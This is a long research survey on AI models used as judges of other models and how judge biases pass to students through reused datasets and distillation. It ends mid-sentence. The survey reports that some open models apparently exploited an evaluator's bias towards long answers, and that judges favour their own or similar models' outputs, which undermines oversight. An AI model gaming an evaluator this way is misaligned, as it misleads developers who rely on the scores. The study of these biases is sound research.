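
### How GPT-4 ranked open models

For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote the 80 questions in MT-Bench, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up, which makes 160 answers per model. GPT-4 rates each answer, and the model's score is the average rating.

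AlpacaEval uses 805 requests that resemble what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. For each one, the evaluator outputs the probability that a model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the average is the model's win rate. By the time of *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo had replaced text-davinci-003 as the baseline and was also the evaluator. The leaderboard had more than 120 models by then.

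Visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena measure human preferences more directly than AI judges do, but Dubois and colleagues point out that live voting costs too much to use while developing a model. AI evaluators are cheap enough to run on every version. The Zephyr team, for example, kept training while their model's scores were still rising. Researchers also use AI evaluators to compare training methods. *RainbowPO* (2024) used AlpacaEval 2 to test improvements to preference optimization.

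A comparison by Zheng and colleagues shows how GPT-4's score can mislead a developer choosing training data. MMLU, in the third column, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in school and professional subjects.

| Data used to fine-tune LLaMA 7B | Tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| 3,000 selected ShareGPT conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
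| All the ShareGPT conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |

A model trained on the 3,000 conversations did as well on MT-Bench as one trained on the full collection, which was 77 times larger, but scored ten points lower on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model the style that GPT-4, and probably people, prefer.

Choosing models by these scores favours the evaluator's taste even when the evaluator labelled none of the training data. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model on text written entirely by people and releases the one that GPT-4 scores highest. Suppose also that the score is the sum of two independent parts, quality and fit with GPT-4's taste, and that the versions vary equally in both. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the released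 version will on average be about $1.54/\sqrt{2}$, or 1.1, standard deviations above the mean in its fit with GPT-4's taste.

Selection of this kind probably affects style much more than political positions. If GPT-4 took three points off for the wrong stance on one of MT-Bench's 80 questions, the average would fall by only 0.04. But a habit such as hedging can affect the score on every question, and a model that hedges habitually will also hedge on political questions, such as those about immigration.

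### Agreement with people

Developers trusted GPT-4's scores largely because they agreed with human judgments. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare pairs of MT-Bench answers. These are the figures for the first answer to each question:

| | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a person | 66% | 85% |
| One person with another | 63% | 81% |
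| Random choice | 33% | 50% |

In the first column, a judge can choose either answer or call a tie, and a verdict that GPT-4 reversed when the answers swapped places also counts as a tie. The second column keeps only comparisons in which both judges picked a winner, which were 859 of the 1,343 between GPT-4 and a person. The percentages imply that both judges called a tie in about a third of the other 484, and that just one of them picked a winner in the rest.

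The 85% therefore describes agreement on the clearer cases. Random guessing also does better with two options than with three, but this explains only part of the difference. GPT-4's $\kappa$, the earlier measure of agreement beyond chance, is about 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without. With or without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with one another. UltraFeedback's figure of about 60% counted ties, so it should be compared with the 66%.

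Agreement also depended on the gap in quality between the two models, rising from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. The high overall figure is therefore a poor guide to agreement on closely matched answers, such as two competent answers that take different sides on immigration.

### Position

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of the answers matters by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asking judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of questions, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 for 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because some of the pairs were almost indistinguishable. Newer models have the bias too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that all nine judges tested leaned towards the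 first answer, even with a prompt meant to prevent it.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Putting the answers in random order needs half as many judgments and works over a large benchmark. Adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency between the two orders to 77.5%, but made each verdict four times as expensive. With random order, position bias adds noise to verdicts on political questions but favours neither side.

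### Length

Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 judged the padded answers better 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

GPT-4 Turbo was more easily swayed by length when the extra text might contain real detail. Dubois and colleagues used it as the evaluator, the baseline and the model under test. It won 22.9% of comparisons with its own normal answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Changing one line of instructions moved the win rate by 41 points, though some of the added detail may have been useful.

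Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. For a model $m$ and a baseline $b$, whose answers to request $x$ have lengths $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, they fit this formula to the evaluator's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The $\theta$ terms are the models' general strengths, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the request, and the $\psi$ terms allow difficulty to affect the two models differently. The middle term is the effect of length. Its size depends on $\phi$, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the $\tanh$ function makes each further increase in length matter less. Setting the lengths equal removes the middle term and gives the corrected win rate:

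$$\text{Win rate}_{\text{LC}} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

For example, suppose two models are equally good, $\phi = 1$, and one model writes answers a standard deviation longer. Since $\tanh(1)$ is 0.76, the model with longer answers would win 68% of the time before the correction and 50% after it.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%, and raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places. The models that fell furthest were open ones trained with reinforcement learning from feedback. Dubois and colleagues say this would be expected if open models had exploited the evaluator's bias towards length. They didn't examine how those models' developers made their choices, so the result suggests selection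 but doesn't prove it.

The correction removes the advantage that a long survey of both sides gets from its length, but not any advantage it gets because the evaluator prefers balance. The same kind of regression could include a term for an answer's stance, whose coefficient would estimate the evaluator's political leaning.

### The judge's own writing

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues thought these data too limited to establish a bias.

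Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used news summaries to test whether models favor their own writing. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarized articles from two collections, then compared their own summaries with those of the other models and of people, without being told who wrote which. For any two models, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries over the other's added up to more than 100%. The rates would have added up to exactly 100% if both models had judged impartially by the same standard.

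GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. To find out whether recognition causes the preference, the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognize their own writing. The models' accuracy rose above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose in proportion. When the team falsely labelled who wrote the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the ones labelled as their own, though only on one of the two collections. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. A model might have learned to write in a way that it also scores highly, without recognizing the writing as its own.

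The simplest remedy is a judge from a company whose models aren't being ranked. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude to grade models from other developers. But this doesn't help if one of those models was trained on Claude's answers.

### Students of the judge

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour their own students. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback requests, and fine-tuned a copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged their students against one another. Write $W_{ij}$ for the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$. The preference leakage score compares each judge's verdict on its own student with the average of the two judges' verdicts on that student:

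$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right), \qquad A_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. Averaged over AlpacaEval 2 and a similar benchmark, Arena-Hard, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama may therefore have similar preferences as judges. The score measures only differences between judges, so it cannot detect a preference they share.

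The bias shrank as the judge became less closely related to the teacher:

| Who wrote the student's training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative (GPT-4o writes, GPT-4 Turbo judges) | 8.9% |
| A distant relative (GPT-4o writes, GPT-3.5 judges) | 2.8% |

A judge's preferences can therefore pass through two rounds of distillation with almost no loss. When the teacher only chose between the student's own answers and the student learned from those choices through DPO, the score was 5.2%.

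The judges were poor at identifying their own students, so recognition is an unlikely cause of the leakage. A small classifier, however, could tell the three students' answers apart 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The remaining half could come from the answers' content or from traces of style that survived the rewriting. Leakage was smallest on mathematics and larger on subjective questions, where values would matter most, but Li and colleagues didn't measure the students' positions.

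They also tested remedies on pairs that people had labelled, measuring how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured one of its students than wrongly favoured the other model. The gap was 17.8 points. Changing the instructions did not reduce it, but adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3.

Judges may also favour unrelated models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. The relationship remained after controlling for accuracy.

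### Judges on moral, political and cultural questions

In recent studies, AI judges identified the position an answer takes about as well as people did. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two graduate students rated how far 100 answers endorsed limits on human rights. GPT-4.1 gave the same rating as one student on 80% of the answers and as the other on 62%, while the students matched each other on 56%. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of political stance had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, compared with 0.77 for people's ratings.

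Judges can agree with one another and still misjudge where the centre of a scale lies. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges scored political leaning, with positive numbers for the left. They agreed very closely (0.84 to 0.91). On average, they gave a left-leaning answer 50, a right-leaning one −62, and one written to be balanced 15.5. All three may have put the centre too far to the right, but there was only one balanced answer, and it could have leaned left itself.

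AI judges from different companies sometimes agree with each other more than with people about which answer is better. On votes from Chatbot Arena with ties left out, Zheng and colleagues found that Claude agreed with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 95% to 96% of cases, while the three models agreed with people in only 83% to 87%. With ties counted, the gap almost disappears for GPT-4, which agreed with Claude 66% of the time and with people 64%. People also disagree among themselves, which limits how well any judge can match them.

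Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used models to grade whether an assistant treated opposing political requests equally well, such as requests for essays for and against a party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed with one another 85% of the time. Anthropic didn't report how often the models agreed with the people, so the results show that the models were consistent with each other but don't show whether their shared standard differs from the public's.

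Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, then rate how far they agreed with each one. When the models weren't told who had written a statement, their agreement averaged over 90%, both with their own statements and with one another's. On Taiwan, DeepSeek's model agreed only 56% with statements by xAI's Grok 2. When the researchers attributed statements about international politics to "a person from China", DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24 points. In *Poli-Bias*, judges looked for bias between pairs of answers about countries in conflict, and hiding the countries' names made little difference.

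Cultural tests show shared errors more clearly because they compare judges with particular groups of people. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), members of five African communities rated how well AI-generated stories fitted their culture. Five judges from four developers matched the Luo ratings closely, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.89, but none reliably matched the AmaXhosa ratings. The judges gave between 60 and 69 to stories that Xichangana representatives scored at 24.5 on average, so combining the judges' scores would not have corrected the error.

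In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) chose 626 images, such as pictures of convenience-store food, on which American and Chinese annotators often disagreed. Three American and three Chinese models rated them, and all six came closer to the Chinese annotators. The models rarely gave low scores, and the Chinese annotators happened to be more generous about most of the images, so the closer match doesn't mean that the models have Chinese tastes. The developer's country made a difference of only about 0.1 on a five-point scale. These judges would have looked much more accurate to a company that checked them only against Chinese annotators than to one that checked them only against Americans.

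### How much a rubric changes

Developers can override a judge's preferences fairly well by writing specific criteria. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two AI judges decided whether answers followed a stated cultural norm and agreed with people about 86% of the time. When they disagreed with people, the judges were usually stricter.

But judges don't always follow the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations and reversed the criterion for judging the answers without changing the answers themselves. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of tests with Google's open model Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been true opposites, but that is unlikely to explain so many unchanged verdicts.

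Even capable judges can read the same criteria differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. In *Jury Duty*, telling the judges to answer as an American moved their ratings in the right direction, but on the Chinese images, five of the six judges still came closer to the Chinese annotators.

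### What a panel of judges can correct

If judges have different biases, a majority vote among several might cancel them out. For this reason, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed a panel of smaller models from different families, which outperformed a single large judge.

Suppose three judges are each wrong with probability $p = 0.2$, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when two or three of them are:

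$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4\%$$

The panel has nearly halved the error rate. Now suppose that in a share $\rho$ of cases all three give the same verdict, right or wrong, for a shared reason, and that otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then $\rho$, and the panel's error rate is

$$\rho\,p + (1-\rho)\times 10.4\%$$

In Kohli's main test, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39. At that level, a panel of three judges that are each wrong 20% of the time is wrong 14.1% of the time, so it prevents less than a third of a single judge's errors. If the judges share all their errors, the panel prevents none of them. When all three favour the careful survey on a question about immigration, for example, voting does not reduce the bias.

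Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and decided whether one sentence followed from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

When all nine AI judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Using judges from different companies helped little. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair, and models from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than other pairs. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely improved the result. Kohli estimated that panels of people contained about twice as much independent information as the AI panel.

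Other judges may share fewer errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so together they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. However, the most accurate judges were more strongly correlated. None of these calculations used contested moral questions, where errors can't be counted because there is no agreed answer.

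Human labels can correct mistakes that the AI judges on a panel share. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which asked how people feel about advertising in AI answers, found that one small model trained on human preferences predicted those preferences better than a vote among eight judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking a panel against a small set of trusted examples to find its shared mistakes. For a question such as whether to reduce immigration, someone must still decide whose answers to trust.

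## How the datasets were reused, and who the teachers are now

GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback once, but anyone can download the ratings and train another model on them. If enough developers did, one company's judgments could have reached hundreds of open models. This is hard to check, because developers don't have to say what they trained on.

### Counting the models

Every model page on Hugging Face has a field where the developer can name the training datasets. A program called Librarian Bot checks that field for the Zephyr team's binarized version of UltraFeedback and lists new models in a Hugging Face log, *Discussion tracking new models trained on HuggingFaceH4/ultrafeedback_binarized*. The early posts list just over 100 repositories. The posts are undated, but two of the model names contain dates in February and March 2024.

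Many of these repositories don't hold a separately trained model. More than a quarter are compressed or converted copies, including seven of TenyxChat-8x7B that one user uploaded at different levels of compression. About 30 others have names containing "test", "debug" or "iter" and come from a few accounts. Fewer than 50 repositories remain. Nine of them are chat models that the company SambaNova made for different languages, including Arabic, Russian and Thai, so GPT-4's ratings of mostly English answers helped train models for speakers of other languages.

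Counting undeclared use would raise the number of models that used UltraFeedback. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that only 136,890 of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on August 8, 2025 (7.1%) named any training data. If the other models had used UltraFeedback equally often, the true number would be about 14 times the declared one. That assumption is doubtful, since many models on the site are abandoned experiments or have nothing to do with language.

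*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that only 24% of 33,964 language models named their training data in their dataset metadata. The researchers then read the model pages of the other 25,807 and found dataset names on just 12%, so about two-thirds of the models named no training data in either place.

A search for one dataset name also misses renamed versions. Argilla published its corrected versions of UltraFeedback under its own names, so a developer who used one of them wouldn't appear in the bot's log. A full count would have to include these versions, along with Alpaca, UltraChat and everything built from them. It would also need to include models built on other models, because a model fine-tuned from Zephyr inherits the effects of UltraFeedback even if its developer never used the dataset. When Jewitt and colleagues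 traced models with at least one "like" back through their ancestors, they could link 39,942 of 152,246 (26%) to a named dataset. That is much better than 7.1%, but most of the models still couldn't be linked to one.

A few models account for most of the use. OpenBMB, which published UltraFeedback, keeps a list of models trained on its data, *Models Trained on Ultra Series*, last updated in August 2025. The list includes Zephyr, a later Zephyr built on Google's Gemma, and three sizes of the Allen Institute's Tülu 2. The original Zephyr is listed with 56,300 downloads and the Gemma version with 284.

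GPT-4's judgments therefore very likely reached hundreds of repositories, but there is much weaker evidence that they reached hundreds of separately trained models that people use.

Reward models extend the reach of AI labels, since a developer can train on a reward model's scores without seeing the labels behind them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. To build their own reward models, they gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 sources on Hugging Face. They put all the pairs with human labels into a first stage of about a million pairs. The tens of millions in the second stage therefore had labels from models or other automatic methods, which suggests that people had labelled only a small part of the public supply.

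### Tracing datasets back to their sources

Datasets are also built from one another. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from 83 popular datasets to their sources. GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini models read each dataset's documentation to identify the datasets it was built from, then repeated the process for those. A program discarded any link whose source was newer than the dataset supposedly built from it, and people checked the links the models identified with low confidence. The resulting graph had 430 datasets and 971 links. An earlier version from the same laboratory, *OpenDataArena* (2025), started from 70 datasets and reached 411 datasets and 941 links. Thirteen more starting points added only 19 datasets, so popular datasets seem to draw on much the same sources.

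The most reused sources, however, are not the ones that OpenAI's models wrote:

| Dataset | What it contains | Datasets built directly from it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems with solutions written by people | 19 |
| GSM8K | School word problems written by people | 14 |
| FLAN | A collection of older language tasks | 7 |
| Alpaca | Requests and answers from text-davinci-003 | 6 |
| ShareGPT (one copy) | Users' conversations with ChatGPT | 5 |

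Alpaca has six direct descendants, which is few for such a famous dataset. Its indirect influence is larger, because some of those descendants have descendants of their own and because developers copied its method without using its data.

Sometimes the same source enters a dataset twice. The documentation of open-instruct-v1, a 2023 collection, traces it to the Self-Instruct data both directly and through Alpaca. Li and colleagues found that 46.48% of the collection's examples were redundant, counting only exact matches of request, input and answer. They attributed this to Self-Instruct entering twice, but most of the exact copies probably have some other origin. Alpaca borrowed only the seed tasks from Self-Instruct, so it shouldn't contain tens of thousands of Self-Instruct's examples word for word.

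Duplicates affect what a model inherits from its teachers, because an answer that appears twice counts twice in training. A developer who combines several datasets to get a wider range of views may unintentionally give one teacher's answers extra weight.

OpenHermes-2.5 has 19 direct sources in the lineage graph, which puts it among the ten datasets with the most. It contains about a million examples, while the first version, according to teknium in *OpenHermes-7B*, had only 242,000. Teknium gathered the data for a series of models built on Llama 2 and Mistral, then released it for others to use, as Willison explains in *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5*. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it scored higher for variety of requests than every other existing dataset, including some twice its size, which helps explain its popularity.

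The graph also shows that OpenHermes-2.5 contains 498 of the 799 questions in TheoremQA, a test of university-level science and mathematics, and 456 of the 690 in SciBench, a similar test. It probably picked them up by accident from Open-Platypus, one of its sources, which contains even more of both. Li and colleagues found a clearer case in Caco-1.3M, a dataset that contains 38% of the Omni-MATH benchmark even though its makers never added the benchmark itself. The questions came from two of its source datasets. A few hundred answers about immigration could pass through several datasets unnoticed in the same way.

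But a link in the graph joins two datasets and doesn't show which model wrote the text. Li and colleagues distinguish five kinds of link. In direct inclusion, the new dataset copies examples from the old one, including the old teacher's answers. In what they call chain-of-thought distillation, the developer keeps the questions but replaces all the answers with new ones from a stronger model. The other three kinds are rewriting questions, combining several sources, and using old examples as seeds for new ones. When the documentation was vague, the program often recorded direct inclusion by default. Many of the 971 links could therefore have passed on a teacher's opinions only through the choice and wording of questions. The graph must also be missing some links, because it can't show sources that a dataset's makers didn't mention.

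### Terms of service and licences

Taori and colleagues banned commercial use of Alpaca for three reasons. Meta had released LLaMA for non-commercial use only, OpenAI's terms forbade using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. A developer could choose another base model and do more work on safety, but OpenAI's restriction applies to any dataset made with its commercial models.

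OpenAI's ban is part of its contract with its customers. A developer who pays for GPT-4's answers has accepted it, but someone who later downloads those answers from Hugging Face may have no agreement with OpenAI. Copyright is unlikely to help OpenAI either, because American law doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without a human author. What counts as competing is also debatable, since a company's chatbot plainly competes with ChatGPT but a university's research model arguably doesn't.

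Later datasets often have permissive licences, which allow commercial use. UltraFeedback and Zephyr, for example, both use the MIT licence. Such a licence is the label that most developers see, but it grants only the rights the publisher has, so it can't release anyone from a promise to OpenAI.

Restrictions also tend to disappear as others reuse the data. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains that lead from a dataset through a model to an application. Where all three had a recognizable licence, a permissive one survived to the application 95.1% of the time. Every category of licence with stronger conditions, including bans on commercial use, survived less than 7% of the time. None of the 89 models trained on Wukong100m, a dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, kept that restriction. The study covers only models that declare their training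 data, and careless developers may be less likely to do that. It also tracks only licence labels, so it would miss a ban in OpenAI's terms of service.

OpenAI is not known to have sued the maker of an open dataset. Alpaca, its GPT-4 version and OpenHermes-2.5 were all still on Hugging Face when Li and colleagues traced them. The expensive case in this field concerned books written by people. The court held that training on the books was fair use, but Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for acquiring and keeping pirated copies, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

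The ban seems to have worked mainly as a deterrent, mostly to large companies and public bodies. Nvidia cited OpenAI's terms as one reason it collected human preferences for HelpSteer3. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) explains why the developers of PLLuM, a family of models funded by the Polish government, limited distillation. Many licences restrict it, it could leave Poland dependent on other countries' models, and a student could inherit its teacher's biases and so fail the project's own standard of neutrality. Models wrote only 5,679 of the 77,574 training examples, or 7.3%. The named teachers are open models from Mistral and Meta, and people annotated the preference data.

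Pęzik and colleagues saw a cultural habit pass from one language to another, though they didn't measure political bias. When asked for a Polish email, a GPT-4-style model used English punctuation and opened with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which sounds unnatural in Polish. Fewer than 100 well-written examples were enough to teach their own models the Polish conventions. This is encouraging for correcting inherited habits, but people agree on email conventions much more easily than on political questions such as immigration.

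The 2026 disputes over covert distillation, such as Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot, involve data other than these open datasets. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in January 2025. The companies making the accusations can close accounts and try to detect suspicious usage. But the collected answers aren't public, so outsiders can't compare the values in them with those of the finished models, which they can do for Alpaca or UltraFeedback.

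### From GPT-4 to Qwen and DeepSeek

Developers can now choose capable teachers whose licences don't ban using their outputs to train competing models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a similarly permissive licence, as does gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Developers can run all of these models on their own computers, without an account with the company that made them.

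The names of Li and colleagues' 83 starting datasets show the change. Older ones include alpaca-gpt4, and newer ones include Raiden-DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-LongCoT-130K, named after an Alibaba reasoning model. Three well-documented families of open models show it in more detail:

- **SmolLM3.** For this small model from July 2025, Hugging Face had Qwen3-32B write reasoning answers. In its new preference pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The team also used Tülu 3's preference data, which GPT-4o had mostly labelled.
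- **Olmo 3.** The Allen Institute used the same contrast between a large and a small Qwen model in November 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote much of the reasoning data, and the requests included some from WildChat. A GPT model still judged some of the preference pairs for the version that answers without long reasoning.
- **Nemotron.** Nvidia's post-training data from early 2025 includes answers from DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen models and Llama. For a later mathematics dataset, gpt-oss-120b wrote the solutions.

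OpenAI's models are therefore still among the teachers, but they no longer dominate. The change may have gone furthest in mathematics and programming, where opinions matter least. Of the 120 datasets in *OpenDataArena*, 34% were for mathematics, 31% for programming and only 21% for general conversation. Li and colleagues also found that new general datasets with no traceable source fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025. Developers who need ordinary conversations may therefore go back to older collections. Hugging Face included part of OpenHermes-2.5 in SmolTalk, the dataset behind SmolLM3's predecessor, so developers were still training new models on GPT-4's 2023 answers a year or more later.

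Pairing a large Qwen model with a small one also changes what a student can inherit. The developer assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so the pair needs no judge, unlike those in UltraFeedback. Since DPO has little effect on features that both answers share, the student should mostly not learn positions that the two Qwen models have in common. If both decline to discuss Taiwan, for instance, training on the pair does little to make the student decline. But if the large model declines politely and the small one gives a muddled answer, training will favour declining.

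### Do students inherit political refusals?

Chinese teachers make inheritance easier to detect because they behave very differently from Western models on some subjects. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English, with a score out of ten for each language. All six Chinese models failed. MiniMax M2 did best, with 5 in Chinese and 6 in English, while DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max scored 0 in both. The benchmark counts the Chinese government's position as a failure, so the scores measure how closely a model follows that position, not its general accuracy.

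R1 did worse than the earlier DeepSeek Chat, which had scored 5 in Chinese. R1's written reasoning included the claim that Taiwan had been "an inseparable part of China's territory since ancient times". When a student model learns from R1's full reasoning, it is trained to reproduce arguments like this one as well as the final answer.

*R1dacted* (2025) looked for the same behaviour in students by putting 10,030 politically sensitive prompts to the six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. In one example, a student avoided a sensitive question by introducing itself as DeepSeek-R1, "an AI assistant independently developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". That wording almost certainly came from the teacher. The example shows that a refusal can pass through distillation, but not how often this happens.

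Four of the six students are built on Qwen models, which may already have learned to avoid the same subjects from Alibaba's training. The other two are built on Meta's Llama, so they provide a better test. If a Llama student refuses questions that the original Llama answers, R1's data are the likely cause. Even then, the result would apply only to DeepSeek's own examples, which aren't public. Open datasets made with R1 are mostly mathematics and code, and may contain almost no questions about Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square protests.

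*R1dacted* appeared before SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, whose training data are public. Researchers could search those data for refusals on Chinese politics, remove them, and train a copy of either model on the rest. If the original model refused more often than the copy, the refusals in the data would be the cause.

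## Which training stage sets a model's values

Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on different datasets and measured the value profile of copies saved during training, to see what the data changed and when. They concluded that SFT largely sets a model's values and that preference optimization rarely changes them. Their figures support the first claim better than the second.

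### Measuring a value profile

The study's questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts about values, written by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o rephrased the prompts as questions and removed purely factual ones. The team chose 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 contested topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty.

Each model answers every question five times. GPT-4o reads each answer $y$ to a question $x$ and gives a probability $p$ for each stance $s$ towards the topic $T$: support, neutral or oppose. Averaging over the topic's questions and answers gives the model's value on that topic:

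$$v_\theta(T)_s = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[p(s \mid x, y, T)\big]$$

The drift magnitude is the change in that number between two saved copies, $t$ and $t'$:

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude for support is 0.15, or 15 points.

Two authors checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 answers, so the results don't depend much on using an OpenAI model as the judge. The meaning of "support" is a bigger problem. It means support for democracy on elections and for fair labour rights on work, so a model that merely agrees with whatever sounds good would count as supportive on both.

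### Two datasets with different profiles

The team fine-tuned the same base models on Alpaca and, separately, on English conversations between people and a free chatbot from WildChat. To estimate the mix of stances in each dataset, they searched it for examples close in meaning to the 550 questions and had GPT-4o classify those too. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive, while in WildChat 72.3% were neutral.

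The students moved in the same directions. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3B's answers by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The other models followed the same general pattern.

One likely cause of the difference is that different OpenAI models wrote the two datasets' answers. Text-davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, wrote WildChat's. In a sample of 500 of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. If that sample is typical, about 45% of WildChat's relevant examples are refusals, and models trained on WildChat learned ChatGPT's caution more than they learned to give balanced answers.

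The requests also differed. Almost any assistant asked to list the benefits of renewable energy will write something supportive, and GPT-4o classified the whole example, including the request. WildChat's training set was also more than five times as large as Alpaca's.

The values in a dataset therefore depend on which version of a model wrote the answers and what people or programs asked it. To know what values a dataset will teach, developers have to measure it, because knowing which company made the teacher model isn't enough.

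### How much UltraFeedback changed

The team next trained their fine-tuned models on two preference datasets: UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which people labelled. They used PPO, DPO and a third method, SimPO, which needs no reference model. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the chosen answer to beat the rejected one by a fixed margin $\gamma$:

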